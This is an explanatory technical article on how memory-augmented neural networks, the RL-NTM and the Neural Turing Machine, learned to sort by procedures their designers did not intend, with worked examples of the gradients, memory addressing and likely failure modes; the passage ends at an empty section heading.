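# Memory-augmented networks that learn to sort by an unintended procedure

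## What it means for a network to learn a sorting algorithm

A memory-augmented neural network is a neural network with a separate memory that it can read from and write to, roughly as a processor uses a computer's main memory. In the mid-2010s, several research groups built such systems to see whether a network could learn a procedure, such as copying a list or adding two numbers, from training instead of being programmed with it. Sorting was a natural test because it has a strict definition (the output contains exactly the items of the input, in order) and computer science has many sorting algorithms with known time and memory requirements.

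Zaremba and Sutskever (2015), in *Reinforcement Learning Neural Turing Machines*, tried a system they called the RL-NTM on sorting. They report reasonable performance, but add that the network "learned an ad-hoc algorithm and made excessive use of its controller memory". The complaint seems odd at first, because a network that outputs the items in order has sorted them, and it is not obvious why its method or the memory it used should matter.

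### The controller and its tapes

Zaremba and Sutskever split their system into a controller and an interface. The controller, a neural network, is the only part that learns. The interface is everything the controller can observe and every operation it can perform.

The RL-NTM's interface consists of three tapes divided into cells. The input tape holds the list, say 3 1 2 1. The controller can read this tape but cannot change it, and at each step it moves the reading head one cell left, one cell right, or not at all. The memory tape's head moves in the same way, but here the controller can also write, storing a vector of real numbers. The controller writes its answer on the output tape, whose head can only stay in place or move forward, so a symbol is final once the head has moved past it.

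At each step the controller receives the cells around the two reading heads and a record of its last actions. It produces the head movements, new content for the current memory cell, and a guess at the next output symbol. The guess counts only if the output head advances.

Small changes to the interface change which procedures will work. If the input head can move both ways, the controller can reverse a list by moving the head to the end of the input tape and writing the symbols out on the way back, without using the memory tape. Zaremba and Sutskever also set a version in which the input head only moves forward, so the controller has to store each symbol on the memory tape as it passes and then read that tape backwards. They are similarly wary of statements like "this model solves addition", because how hard addition is depends on how the digits reach the model.

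The memory tape is external memory, meaning storage outside the controller. The controller also has its own memory. One of the RL-NTM's controllers was a plain LSTM (long short-term memory), a recurrent network that carries a fixed-size set of numbers from each step to the next, and those numbers are its controller memory. *Neural Turing Machines* (Graves, Wayne and Danihelka, 2014) describes a system with a matrix of memory cells instead of a tape. It compares the controller to a computer's processor, the matrix to RAM, and the controller's internal state to the registers inside the processor.

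A longer list needs more memory, which external memory can supply. In the Neural Turing Machine, extra memory locations add no trainable parameters. Designers fix the size of controller memory before training, and in an LSTM the number of parameters grows with the square of the number of units. In theory, a recurrent network with the right connections and weights can simulate any procedure. But real hardware stores numbers with finite precision, so a fixed set of them can keep only a limited number of items distinct. A procedure that holds the whole list in controller memory therefore has a maximum list length.

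### What the network learns from

Most of these systems, including the Neural Turing Machine of Graves and colleagues, learn from input-output pairs. For example, the network receives 3 1 2 1 with the target 1 1 2 3, and training adjusts its weights to make the target more probable. The pair doesn't include the steps in between. Cai, Shin and Song (2017), in *Making Neural Programming Architectures Generalize via Recursion*, point out that the space of possible programs is enormous and that collecting enough examples to single out one program is impractical.

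An execution trace, which is a step-by-step record of what a procedure reads, writes, moves and outputs, removes most of that freedom. In *Neural Programmer-Interpreters*, Reed and de Freitas (2015) trained a network on traces from a teacher program. At each step, the network had to predict the next subprogram to call, the arguments to pass to it, and whether to stop. Training maximized the log probability of the whole trace, which is the sum of the log probabilities of those three predictions over all steps. The method needs far fewer examples because each one contains much more information, but someone must already know the algorithm and be able to write out its steps.

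The remaining signal is reward. The network acts, and a score comes back. Zaremba and Sutskever needed this because moving a head is a discrete choice, and backpropagation, the standard way of computing how to adjust a network's weights, requires quantities that vary smoothly. They used a method called REINFORCE. Write p(a₁, …, a_T) for the probability that the controller takes a given sequence of actions, and R for the total reward that follows. The quantity to maximize is the expected reward:

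J = Σ p(a₁, …, a_T) · R(a₁, …, a_T)

The sum runs over every possible sequence of actions, which is far too many to compute. REINFORCE samples some sequences instead. It then shifts the weights along the gradient

∇J = E[ R · Σₜ ∇ log p(aₜ | earlier actions) ]

so that actions become more probable in proportion to the reward that came with them.

The RL-NTM's controller learned what to write through backpropagation and where to move through REINFORCE. The reward was the log probability that the controller assigned to the desired output symbols, so it came from input-output pairs and did not specify the procedure for producing the output.

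### Sorting 3 1 2 1 by hand

How open is open? Even a list of four numbers allows some very different procedures.

Insertion sort builds a sorted list one item at a time, the way most people arrange a hand of cards. To sort 3 1 2 1, it starts with the 3. The 1 goes in front of it, giving 1 3. The 2 moves past the 3 and stops at the 1, giving 1 2 3. The last 1 moves past the 3 and the 2 and stops at the other 1, giving 1 1 2 3. This takes six comparisons, the maximum for four items. For n items the maximum is n(n−1)/2, so doubling the list roughly quadruples the work. In an ordinary array the method needs almost no extra space, because it shifts items around within the list. The RL-NTM can't do this because its input tape is read-only and its output can't be changed once written, so it has to keep the growing sorted list in n cells of the memory tape.

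Counting sort doesn't compare items with each other. The possible values must be known in advance, say 1, 2 and 3, and the procedure keeps a counter for each. If one pass over the list counts two 1s, one 2 and one 3, the procedure writes out 1, 1, 2, 3. For n items and k possible values, the time grows as n + k, and the number of counters stays at k however long the list gets. If k is small, the counters might all fit in controller memory, and the memory tape would stay blank. The procedure can't sort a list that contains a 4, because it has no counter for that value.

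Repeated scanning stores only the last value written and the best candidate for the next one. A sweep to the right along the input tape finds the smallest value larger than the last one written, and the sweep back writes one copy for every match. On 3 1 2 1, the first sweep finds 1 and the sweep back writes 1 1. Two more round trips write the 2 and the 3, and a final sweep finds nothing larger and ends the run. On an input of length n, each distinct value takes a round trip of about 2n moves, so sorting n different values takes about 2n² moves.

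This last procedure suits a machine with little working memory, though it looks wasteful. *Space-Time Trade-offs for Stack-Based Algorithms* (2012) describes a model much like the RL-NTM's input and output tapes, with a read-only input that the algorithm may scan as often as necessary and a write-only output. In the strictest version of the model, the algorithm has only a constant number of variables. Repeated scanning also closely resembles selection sort, the textbook method that repeatedly picks out the smallest remaining item. A University of Washington course table lists selection sort's running time as order n² in both the best and worst cases, with constant extra space.

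| Procedure | Steps for n items | Working memory on the tapes | Needs a fixed set of values? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insertion sort | order n² at worst, order n if the list is already in order | n cells | No |
| Counting sort | order n + k, for k possible values | k counters | Yes |
| Repeated scanning | order n × d, for d distinct values; n² at worst | two values | No |

Some general methods are faster. Heap sort, which Graves and colleagues had in mind for their own sorting test, takes on the order of n log n steps. For a thousand items, that is about ten thousand steps, compared with a million for a method that takes n² steps.

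### Answers and procedures

All of these procedures turn 3 1 2 1 into 1 1 2 3, and someone who saw only the input and output lists could not tell which one was running. Computer scientists commonly distinguish a function from the algorithm that computes it. Yanofsky's *Towards a Definition of an Algorithm* gives the example of quicksort and mergesort, which are different algorithms for the same function. *When are two algorithms the same?* (2025) has a starker example, the problem of finding the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects every point in a network. A brute-force search through all the possibilities gives the same answer as a fast method but takes far more computation.

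Identical answers are too weak a test for "the same algorithm", but a better test is surprisingly hard to find. In *When are two algorithms the same?*, Blass, Dershowitz and Gurevich (2008) argue that no precise rule captures the idea. One of their examples is Euclid's method for finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers. One version divides and keeps the remainder, while another repeatedly subtracts the smaller number from the larger. People can reasonably disagree about whether these are one algorithm or two. The difference vanishes if a programmer writes both for a very simple machine, where the natural way to divide is by repeated subtraction.

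Whether a network runs insertion sort may similarly depend on how finely one describes the steps. It is more useful to ask which of insertion sort's properties the learned procedure shares, because those properties are why people want a known algorithm.

The most important property of a sorting algorithm is that it works on lists of every length. In insertion sort, the items already placed are in order, and each insertion keeps them in order, so the algorithm correctly sorts a list of any length. Cai and colleagues say a network has the matching property, perfect generalization, if it gives the right answer for any input of any length. Testing a network on a finite set of lists cannot establish this.

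A known algorithm also has bounds on its steps and memory, each as a function of n. The RL-NTM had a step limit, but its designers imposed it from outside. When the number of remaining steps equalled the number of remaining output symbols, the system forced the controller to produce one symbol per step. This limit guarantees that the run will end but does nothing to make the answer right.

It also matters how the network handles repeated values, an empty list, a list already in order, and a value that never came up in training. A version of repeated scanning that writes each value only once would return 1 2 3 for the input 3 1 2 1. It would sort every list without repeats correctly, so a test set of distinct numbers would never expose the error. Ties also matter when items carry labels, as database records do. The version that writes on its way back to the left reverses the original order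 of items with equal keys, which some users would count as an error.

A network can depart from the intended algorithm and still keep the guarantees. *Improving the Universality and Learnability of Neural Programmer-Interpreters with Combinator Abstraction* (2018) describes a system that learned one pass over a list, the central step of a sort, from a reward for completing the task. It succeeded in 79% of 100 runs. Some successful runs learned a pass of bubble sort, which swaps neighbours so that the largest item moves to the end. Others learned a pass of selection sort, which keeps a pointer on the largest item so far. Full sorting procedures built on these passes succeeded in 62% of 100 runs, and both bubble sort and selection sort appeared among them. Both algorithms are correct, and the reward for completing the task did not favour either.

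Other learned procedures are correct only near the training data. Graves and colleagues trained an LSTM with no external memory and a Neural Turing Machine to copy sequences of up to 20 items, and both copied those lengths almost perfectly. On longer sequences the LSTM deteriorated quickly, and the stretch it copied correctly at the start became shorter as the sequence grew. The Neural Turing Machine could copy much longer sequences, though on one of 120 items it copied an item twice, which shifted every later item back one place. Beyond 128 items it ran out of memory locations and overwrote its earlier entries. Cai and colleagues suspect that networks fail on longer inputs because they come to depend on incidental features of their training examples, such as input length.

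Counting can fail in the same way. In another of Graves and colleagues' tasks, the Neural Turing Machine had to copy a sequence a given number of times and then write an end marker. Training used between one and ten repetitions. When the researchers asked for more, the network still copied fairly accurately but lost count, writing an end marker after every repetition beyond the eleventh. They attributed this to the use of a single scaled number to represent how many copies to make. A network that learned counting sort with counters like that would pass any test on short lists but go wrong once a value occurred more than about ten times.

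## The RL-NTM sorting result of 2015

Zaremba and Sutskever list sorting among the tasks they "found to be too difficult", and in the next sentence report reasonable performance on it. The two statements are compatible, but seeing why requires knowing how the RL-NTM ran, what its training rewarded, and which tasks it solved outright.

### One run of the system

At each step, the controller produces a set of move probabilities for each of its three heads. The input and memory heads can move left, stay or move right, and the output head can stay or advance. The system draws one move at random from each set. The controller also gives a probability for every possible output symbol, and training compares these probabilities with the correct symbol whenever the output head advances.

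A controller that keeps waiting to write never receives a direct learning signal. Zaremba and Sutskever could have let it run until it wrote something, but they call that strategy unstable and computationally infeasible. They instead fixed a step limit and forced the controller to write any remaining symbols at the end of a run. For reversing a 15-symbol list, the limit was 30 steps, so the controller could spend about 15 steps reading before it had to write at every step.

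Training also followed a curriculum, starting with short inputs and moving on to longer ones. Without the curriculum, the system failed on every task except at lengths of around five symbols.

The network was tiny, with 35 LSTM cells and 30 addresses on its memory tape, according to the May 2015 version of the paper. The January 2016 revision says only that the memory "consists of 35 real values", which could refer to the LSTM's internal state or to the vector stored in one cell of the tape. These two readings lead to different estimates of how much the controller could have held. The estimates below use the May 2015 figure for the LSTM.

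### Two kinds of gradient

Zaremba and Sutskever's objective is the expected reward J, written here with the controller's weights θ:

J(θ) = Σ p(a | θ) · R(a, θ), where R(a, θ) = Σᵢ log q(yᵢ | x, a, θ)

The sequence of moves a₁, …, a_T is written a, and p(a | θ) is its probability. In the inner sum, yᵢ is the correct symbol at position i of the output, x is what the controller has read so far, and q is the probability the controller gives to the correct symbol. If q is 1 for every symbol, R is zero, its highest value. Less confident or mistaken predictions make R negative.

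θ appears in both p and R, so the product rule splits the gradient in two:

∇J = Σ R(a, θ) · ∇p(a | θ) + Σ p(a | θ) · ∇R(a, θ)

The system has to estimate both sums from sampled runs. That is simple for the second, which is already an average over sequences. The first isn't, because ∇p is not a probability. REINFORCE gets around this with the identity ∇p = p · ∇log p, which holds whenever p is not zero. The network gives every move some probability, so the condition is met. Substituting it gives

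∇J = E[ R(a, θ) · Σₜ ∇log p(aₜ | a₁, …, aₜ₋₁) ] + E[ ∇R(a, θ) ]

The first term trains the head movements with REINFORCE. The second uses ordinary backpropagation along the sampled run to train the symbol predictions and the vectors written to memory.

Both terms are correct on average, but the first is much noisier. Suppose the controller makes a single decision, either moving the memory head or leaving it in place with equal probability, and one weight sets the odds. Moving leads to a total reward of −10 and staying to −12, so training should favour moving. The derivative of log p with respect to the weight is ½ for moving and −½ for staying, so a run that moves yields an estimate of −5 and a run that stays yields +6. The average, 0.5, is the correct gradient and favours moving, but each update after a run that moves makes moving less likely.

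Subtracting a baseline, a guess at the expected reward, fixes this. With a baseline of −11, the two rewards become +1 and −1, and both runs yield exactly 0.5. The subtraction leaves the average unchanged as long as the baseline does not depend on the chosen move, because the probabilities of all moves add up to 1 and the gradient of a constant is zero.

The RL-NTM used a separate LSTM to produce a baseline bₜ for every step t. This second network first read the whole input tape, so that it could recognise a hard example and lower its expectations, and training minimized the sum of (Rₜ − bₜ)², with Rₜ the reward from step t to the end. The designers also credited each move only with the rewards that came after it, since a move cannot affect earlier ones. The full REINFORCE term is then

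E[ Σₜ (Rₜ − bₜ) · ∇log p(aₜ | a₁, …, aₜ₋₁) ]

Zaremba and Sutskever say that all these techniques were crucial to solving their tasks.

With this many parts, a bug could easily look like a limit of the method. Zaremba admits in his doctoral thesis, *Learning Algorithms from Data* (2016), that the early implementations were wrong. The two researchers found the errors with a gradient checker, which computes the expected gradient exactly, without sampling. It uses a problem small enough to list every possible sequence of moves, runs each sequence once, and weights the result by its probability. This check makes a wrong gradient a less likely reason for the trouble with sorting, but it doesn't test whether the noise was low enough to learn from.

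### What the RL-NTM solved

The paper reports full results on five tasks. The lengths and step limits in the table come from the May 2015 version, which has no row for Copy. The results for the two controllers come from the revision.

| Task | Example | Longest input | Step limit | Plain LSTM | Direct-access LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy | 4 7 2 → 4 7 2 | not given | not given | solved | solved |
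| DuplicatedInput | 4 4 4 7 7 7 → 4 7 | 20 | 60 | solved | solved |
| Reverse | 4 7 2 → 2 7 4 | 15 | 30 | failed | solved |
| ForwardReverse | 4 7 2 → 2 7 4, input head cannot go back | 15 | 30 | failed | solved |
| RepeatCopy | 2, then 4 7 → 4 7 4 7 | 10 | 50 | failed | solved |

The plain LSTM solved only the two tasks in which the input head moves once from left to right and the controller writes as it goes. The other three required a change to the controller. In a plain LSTM, a symbol must pass through the network's internal state to get from the input to the output, so the network must learn to encode and decode it. The direct-access controller provides shortcuts by adding the current input symbol directly to the memory cell and the output, and the memory content to the output and the neighbouring cells. The LSTM scales these additions by a number between 0 and 1.

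The shortcuts help a great deal with tasks that only rearrange symbols, because the LSTM no longer has to store the symbols and can be used to choose where to move. Zaremba considers the need for them a drawback, since they suit these particular tasks and would not help on many others.

Published traces show that the same kind of controller learned two ways to reverse a list. In the Reverse task, the input head could move backward, and the controller reversed G8C33EA6W without using the available memory tape. In ForwardReverse, the head could only move forward, which ruled out this easier method, so the controller stored the 15 symbols of WE3GLPA67CR68FY on the tape and read them back in the opposite order.

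The RL-NTM did not always learn to use its memory tape. Zaremba and Sutskever also tried RepeatCopy with an input head that could only move forward, but the attempt failed. The obvious solution is to copy the list to the tape and read it back several times. In the trace they published, the memory head moves at random and the tape is of no use to the controller. They say their learning algorithms could not recover from such a pattern.

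The May 2015 version reports a success rate of at least 80% on ForwardReverse, based on five successful runs, but adds that the task was very sensitive to the training settings and that good ones took substantial effort to find. The code release, *rlntm*, by ilyasu (Sutskever's user name) and Zaremba, describes the experiments as "fragile" and reports that only 30% to 50% of random seeds gave the desired result. Training the forward-only reversal took about 10,000 updates, or three days on a workstation.

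### What the paper says about sorting

The paper lists sorting as a difficult task, along with long addition in base 3 and the forward-only RepeatCopy. The May 2015 version defines failure as settling on an incorrect pattern of memory access, which makes a perfect solution impossible. By that definition, a network could sort many lists correctly and still have failed.

The complaint about "controller memory" most naturally refers to the LSTM's internal state. The paper calls the memory tape an interface, which puts it outside the controller. Calling heavy use of the tape excessive would also be odd, since the tape was there for the controller to use. On this reading, the LSTM stored most of what it needed in its own cells and used the tape little or not at all.

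Zaremba and Sutskever do not publish the evidence behind the sentence. They give no accuracy, list length or run trace for sorting, and the only failure they illustrate is on RepeatCopy. They do not say whether the controller was the plain LSTM or the direct-access version. They also report no ablation, such as blanking the tape during a run to see whether the answers get worse, which would have tested the interpretation directly. The instructions for ilyasu and Zaremba's code cover forward-only reversal and RepeatCopy but do not mention sorting. Zaremba's thesis, written a year after the first version of the paper, repeats the sentence almost word for word and adds no measurements.

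"Reasonable performance" is therefore hard to interpret, especially because a network can guess parts of a sorted list without reading the input. If 15 symbols are drawn at random from the numbers 1 to 30, the chance that at least one of them is a 1 is 1 − (29/30)¹⁵, or about 40%. A network that ignored the input and always wrote 1 first would get that symbol right about 40% of the time, compared with about 3% for a random guess. The smallest item is 1 or 2 in about 64% of lists. Later positions are less predictable but still cluster, and the middle item is usually near 15. Some of the reported performance could have come from these statistics if it was the share of correct symbols, but the result is much more impressive if it was the share of lists sorted without error.

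An "ad-hoc algorithm" may also be a mixture of rules that work most of the time. In Zaremba's example, a network learning addition could memorize the sums of all pairs of two-digit numbers, split longer numbers into two-digit blocks, and add the blocks separately. It would often be right but would fail whenever one block carried into the next.

### Procedures that would fit the description

Without a trace of the network's steps, any account of what it did is a reconstruction, but its size and step limits make some procedures more plausible than others. The calculations here assume that sorting, like the reversal tasks, used 30 symbols, at most 15 items and at most 30 steps, though none of these figures is confirmed for sorting.

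The explanation that best fits is that the controller sorts by counting. It only needs to know how many times each symbol occurred, because the order of the input doesn't affect the sorted list. For 15 items drawn from 30 symbols, there are about 230 billion possible sets of counts, so storing one takes roughly 38 bits, or little more than one bit per cell across 35 LSTM cells. Reversing a list takes about twice as much memory, because the controller has to remember which symbol stood at each position. There are 30¹⁵ possible lists, so storing one takes about 74 bits.

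The LSTM could give each symbol its own counter. It has 35 cells, so 30 counters would leave five for everything else, such as keeping track of whether it is reading or writing. On the list 3 1 2 1, the counters for 1, 2 and 3 would go from 0 0 0 to 0 0 1, then 1 0 1, 1 1 1 and 2 1 1. The controller would then repeatedly write the smallest symbol with a count above zero and subtract one from that count, producing 1 1 2 3. Each item takes one step to read and one to write, so 15 items take 30 steps, exactly the limit for reversal, and the memory head never has to move.

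An LSTM cell is well suited to counting, within limits. At every step the network multiplies the cell's old content by a number between 0 and 1, called the forget gate, and adds something new. A perfect counter needs a forget gate of exactly 1. If the gate settles at 0.98, a count of 2 from the first steps shrinks to about 1.1 by step 30, and the controller may well treat it as a 1, which would drop one of two equal items from the output. The count is still above 1.6 after ten steps, so the the problem would hardly show on lists of five. It would get steadily worse on lists longer than those in training, much as the Neural Turing Machine miscounted when tested on more repetitions than it was trained on.

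Repeated scanning of the input, by contrast, fits badly, because it needs to hold only two values and so uses little controller memory. It is also slow. A random list of 15 items drawn from 30 symbols has about 12 different values, so making one 30-move round trip for each value takes about 360 steps. With a limit of 30, the system would have started forcing out symbols before the first round trip was over. Insertion sort on the memory tape is also slow, because the head moves one cell at a time and the number of moves grows with the square of the list length. If the limit for sorting was similar to the limits for the other tasks, it ruled out this textbook way of using the tape.

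The limit may have been higher, though Zaremba and Sutskever note that none of the tasks their system solved needs more than linear time, so the RL-NTM never used its theoretical ability to run as long as a problem requires. A higher limit would allow compromises between the two methods. For example, a controller could count the symbols from 1 to 10 on a first pass, write them out, and return for 11 to 20 and then 21 to 30, which would take about 90 steps and ten counters.

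### Why training might bypass the tape

Nobody has tested why the network relied on its internal state. The two gradients may explain it, but this is an inference from how the system learned.

The LSTM can store information in its own cells without moving a head. Once the system has sampled a run, backpropagation computes exactly how each weight affected the predictions in that run, including through the internal state, so every example improves the counters a little.

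To store something on the tape and use it later, the controller must write a useful vector, move away without overwriting it, return near the same cell at the right moment, and use what it reads there. Backpropagation can improve the written vector only if the head comes back, because otherwise the vector affects no later prediction and its gradient is zero. Whether the head comes back depends on moves that REINFORCE has to learn from sampled rewards.

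Early in training, the system's moves are close to random, so it finds the right sequence only by luck. To reverse five symbols through the tape, the memory head has to take about five steps one way and five steps back. If left, stay and right are equally likely, a given sequence of ten moves occurs once in about 59,000 runs. The RL-NTM trained on batches of 200, and its successful tasks took fewer than 20,000 updates, so training comprised up to 4 million runs, in which the right sequence would occur dozens of times. For 15 symbols and 30 moves, the chance is about one in 200 trillion. These odds ignore the other heads and the partial reward for a partly correct sequence. Still, they fit the report that without a curriculum the system learned only at lengths of around five.

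The curriculum may have made things worse for sorting in particular. It begins with short lists, which fit easily in the controller's 35 cells. By the time the lists were long enough for the tape to be useful, the network would already have had a working method that didn't use it. Any change towards using the tape would at first have lowered the reward. The objective doesn't penalize the use of internal memory, so nothing in training encouraged the change. Zaremba suspects something similar happens in plain LSTMs trained on addition. He argues that nothing restricts them to part of their state, so they spread easy examples over all of it and must then reorganize to fit harder ones. If so, training produces "excessive" use of controller memory by default.

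The same training succeeded with the tape on ForwardReverse. One difference that may explain this is how much the direct-access controller helps with each task. Its shortcuts carry a symbol from the input to the tape and from the tape to the output, which is all that reversal requires once the heads move correctly. Sorting with the tape also requires the controller to compare symbols, and the shortcuts do not help with that. Counting the symbols internally avoids the comparison.

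Evidence suggests that the noisy gradient was not the only problem. *Learning Simple Algorithms from Examples* (2016), a follow-up that replaced REINFORCE with another reinforcement learning method, Q-learning, attributes the bottleneck to the controller's capabilities rather than the search for good moves. Zaremba's thesis supports this with a comparison in which he gave controllers the correct moves during training, leaving them only the symbols to learn. They still failed on sufficiently long inputs. However, the tasks were copying, reversing and arithmetic, and none used the memory tape. Controllers may have additional trouble when they must discover the moves themselves.

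The same experiment on sorting would distinguish between the two explanations. If a controller learned to sort through the tape when given the head movements, the obstacle was the search for those movements. If it still counted in its own cells, the cause would be the controller and what the objective rewards.

Zaremba and Sutskever first blamed the way the tape worked. After the sorting sentence, the May 2015 version suggests that a differentiable memory, one that backpropagation can train throughout, may be easier to learn with. The controller reads a little from every cell of such a memory at once, in proportions that can change smoothly, instead of moving a head to one position. The computation per step therefore grows with the size of the memory. The revision drops that suggestion and proposes instead that the system may need to learn a model that predicts the effects of its moves. Graves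 and colleagues had already reported a sorting result with a differentiable memory in 2014.

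## The Neural Turing Machine that turned priorities into addresses

Graves and colleagues published a trace of their Neural Turing Machine's memory while it sorted, which is missing for the RL-NTM. They had been looking for heap sort, but the network calculated a position in memory from each item's sort key, wrote the item there, and then read through the memory in order. They trained it only on pairs of inputs and correct outputs, with no reward and no sampled moves, so a network can arrive at an unintended procedure without reinforcement learning.

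### Reading and writing everywhere at once

A head of the Neural Turing Machine spreads its attention over all N rows of the memory matrix, giving each row a weight between 0 and 1. The weights add up to 1. If M(i) is the content of row i and w(i) is the head's weight on that row, a read returns

r = Σᵢ w(i) · M(i)

The head reads exactly what row 40 contains if all the weight is on that row, and a blend of rows 40 and 41 if the weight is split 0.7 to 0.3 between them.

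A write erases and then adds. The controller supplies an erase vector e, with entries between 0 and 1, and an add vector a. Each row then changes according to

M(i) ← M(i) · [1 − w(i) · e] + w(i) · a

where the multiplications work entry by entry. A row with zero weight stays as it was.

Both operations vary smoothly with the weights, so backpropagation can train where the heads point.

Each head produces its weights in four steps. The first is content lookup. The controller outputs a key k, and the system compares it with every row using cosine similarity K, which is highest when two vectors point in the same direction:

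w_c(i) = exp(β · K[k, M(i)]) / Σⱼ exp(β · K[k, M(j)])

The number β is positive, and a larger β concentrates the weight on the best match. Next, a gate g between 0 and 1 mixes the result with the head's weights from the previous time step:

w_g(i) = g · w_c(i) + (1 − g) · w_prev(i)

At g = 0 the head ignores the lookup and starts from where it was. The third step shifts the weights along the memory. The controller gives a weight s to each allowed move, such as one row back, no move, or one row forward:

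w_s(i) = Σⱼ w_g(j) · s(i − j)

Row numbers wrap around, so moving one row past the end leads back to row 0. The last step sharpens the result with an exponent γ of at least 1:

w(i) = w_s(i)^γ / Σⱼ w_s(j)^γ

Sharpening counteracts the blur caused by shifts. If the three moves have weights 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1, a shift spreads a head focused on a single row over three rows. Sharpening with γ = 2 squares the weights to 0.01, 0.64 and 0.01, then rescales them to about 0.015, 0.97 and 0.015. Without sharpening, the blur would build up until the head no longer pointed to a particular row.

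The network can also combine lookup and shift. In another task, it saw a list of items, then one of them again, and had to output the item that came next. Graves and colleagues found that the network wrote a compressed summary of each item to memory. When the query item appeared, it recomputed that item's summary, looked up the matching row and shifted by one. Nobody had specified this method either, and it worked almost perfectly on lists twice as long as any in training.

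### The priority sort task

In the sorting task, each input was a list of 20 random binary vectors, each with a priority drawn uniformly between −1 and 1. The network had to output the 16 vectors with the highest priorities, in order of priority, without the priorities themselves.

Graves and colleagues limited the sort to 16 items because they wanted to see whether the network would use a heap sort of depth 4. A heap is a tree in which no item is smaller than the items directly below it, so the largest is at the top. A heap of 16 items has four levels below the top, which gives it a depth of 4. Heap sort removes the top item and puts the last item of the tree in its place. It then swaps that item downwards, each time with the larger of the two below, until the tree is in order again. On 3 1 2 1, the 3 starts at the top, with 1 and 2 below it and the other 1 at the bottom. After the 3 is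 removed, the bottom 1 moves to the top and swaps with the 2. The 2 is removed next, and then the two 1s.

The trace showed a much simpler procedure. After inspecting the memory, the researchers guessed that each item's priority determined where the network wrote it. They fitted a linear function of priority to the observed write locations, and it matched them closely. The network then read the locations in increasing order, which retrieved the items in sorted order.

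Here is how such a rule could work if it used all 128 rows. Let an item with priority p go to the row nearest to

row = 63.5 × (1 − p)

so that priority 1 goes to row 0 and priority −1 to row 127. Suppose the items arrive with priorities 0.2, −0.5 and 0.9. They go to rows 51, 95 and 6. Reading from row 0 upwards gives 0.9, 0.2 and −0.5, the correct order, although the network never compared one item with another.

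Computer scientists would recognise most of this as bucket sort, though Graves and colleagues do not use the name. Bucket sort divides the range of possible keys into equal intervals, puts each item into the bucket for its interval, sorts within each bucket, and then empties the buckets in order. It resembles counting sort, except that a bucket can cover many different keys. When the keys are spread evenly, most buckets hold very few items, so the method is fast. The linear fit is evidence of something like the buckets, but not of any sorting inside them.

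The network may have learned this rule because it suits the task and is easy to learn, but no experiment has tested this explanation. With uniform priorities, equal intervals of priority receive equal numbers of items on average, so a linear map from priority to address spreads the items evenly over the memory. The network can also apply the rule to each item as it arrives, without waiting for the rest. A rough version of the rule already gets much of the order right, so training can improve it step by step, whereas a half-learned heap sort might be of little use.

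The network also had few steps in which to use a heap. If it takes in or outputs one vector per step, a run lasts about 36 steps. Sorting by comparing pairs needs at least 57 comparisons in the worst case, because there are about 10¹⁷ possible orderings of 16 items out of 20 and each comparison can at best halve the number of orderings left. Several heads might allow several comparisons per step, but in a heap each swap depends on the one before.

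Sorting needed a much larger network than copying did.

| System | Heads, copying | Parameters, copying | Heads, sorting | Parameters, sorting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Turing Machine, feedforward controller | 1 | 17,162 | 8 | 508,305 |
| Neural Turing Machine, LSTM controller | 1 | 67,561 | 5 | 269,038 |
| LSTM without external memory | none | 1,352,969 | none | 384,424 |

Both Neural Turing Machines had 128 memory rows of 20 numbers each, and both sorted substantially better than the LSTM alone. The feedforward version is especially informative because its controller carries no internal state from one step to the next. It cannot keep the list in controller memory, as the RL-NTM apparently did, so whatever it needs later has to go through the matrix.

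### When two items share a row

A rule that turns priorities into rows fails if two items get the same row. Suppose each of the 20 items goes to one of 128 equally likely rows. The first can go anywhere, the second has 127 free rows out of 128, the third 126, and so on. The chance that all 20 end up in different rows is

(127/128) × (126/128) × … × (109/128) ≈ 0.21

About 79% of lists have at least one collision. Each of the 190 pairs of items collides with probability 1/128, so a list has about 1.5 collisions on average. Collisions among the four lowest items don't matter because those items are not part of the answer, but this improves the odds only a little. If writes also spill into neighbouring rows and every item needs an empty row on each side, only about 0.6% of lists avoid interference.

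The erase vector determines what happens in a collision. With full erasure, the second item replaces the first, and with no erasure, the row holds their sum. For example, 1 0 1 and 0 1 1 add to 1 1 2, which shows that both items had a 1 in the last place but not which item had a 1 in the first place.

The network must have had some way around this if it sorted most lists correctly. Graves and colleagues do not describe one, so what follows is conjecture.

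Blurred writes could help separate items whose positions are close together. Suppose the rule gives items A and B the positions 40.1 and 40.4, which both round to row 40. If the head instead splits each write between the two nearest rows, without erasing, it adds 0.9 of A to row 40 and 0.1 to row 41, then 0.6 of B to row 40 and 0.4 to row 41. For any one bit, the two rows then contain 0.9 and 0.1 if only A has a 1, 0.6 and 0.4 if only B does, 1.5 and 0.5 if both do, and zeros if neither does. Two heads reading both rows could in principle separate the items, provided the controller can also work out how each write was split. The paper describes a version of the shift that splits weight in this way, so that a shift of 6.7 puts 0.3 of the weight on a move of six rows and 0.7 on a move of seven.

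Several write heads could also store each item in several places, with each head using a different rule to choose the address. Two items that collide under one rule might be far apart under another. The controller would then have to combine the copies when reading, which could account for some of the extra parameters.

The number of heads suggests that the linear mapping from priority to address is only part of the procedure. If it were the whole procedure, sorting should need about as many heads as copying, because each item requires one write and one read. Yet the feedforward controller needed eight heads for its best performance. Graves and colleagues suggest that this reflects the difficulty of sorting while operating on one vector at a time, since a feedforward controller with a single read head sees only one stored vector per step. That explanation makes most sense if the network compares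 items at some point, perhaps to settle collisions between items assigned to the same address.

Reading the items back is also difficult. Twenty items spread over 128 rows are more than six rows apart on average, and the gaps vary. A head that moves one row per step would spend most of its time on empty rows and could not output 16 items in 16 steps. The network must therefore skip the gaps, divide the memory among several heads, or pack the items into fewer rows, which would make collisions more common. The linear fit does not show which of these happens.

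### Clustered priorities and longer lists

Even with a good way of separating pairs, the procedure would depend on how the priorities are distributed. If all 20 lie between 0.5 and 0.6, the rule above has only eight rows for them, rows 25 to 32, so at least 12 items must go to a row that already holds another. Heap sort would not be affected, because it only compares which of two priorities is larger. An ordinary bucket sort would slow down but still give the right answer, because it sorts within each bucket.

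Longer lists cause the same problem more gradually. With 40 items, the chance that all of them get different rows is about one in a thousand, and with more than 128 it is zero. Adding rows to the memory might not help, because the trained network might still use the old scale and leave the new rows empty.

A priority outside the training range could cause a worse error. If the network extended the straight line to a priority of 1.2, it would compute a position of about −13. Row numbers wrap around, so the item would go to row 115, among the lowest priorities, and the most important item in the list would probably be missing from the answer. A real network may not extrapolate in a straight line, but its training doesn't specify what it should do instead.

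All this follows from the fitted rule and has not been observed in the original network. A simple test would be to train the network on uniformly distributed priorities, then give it lists of the same length whose priorities fall within a narrow band. A network that compares items should do far better on these lists than one that relies on addresses alone.

### The better-tested case of copying

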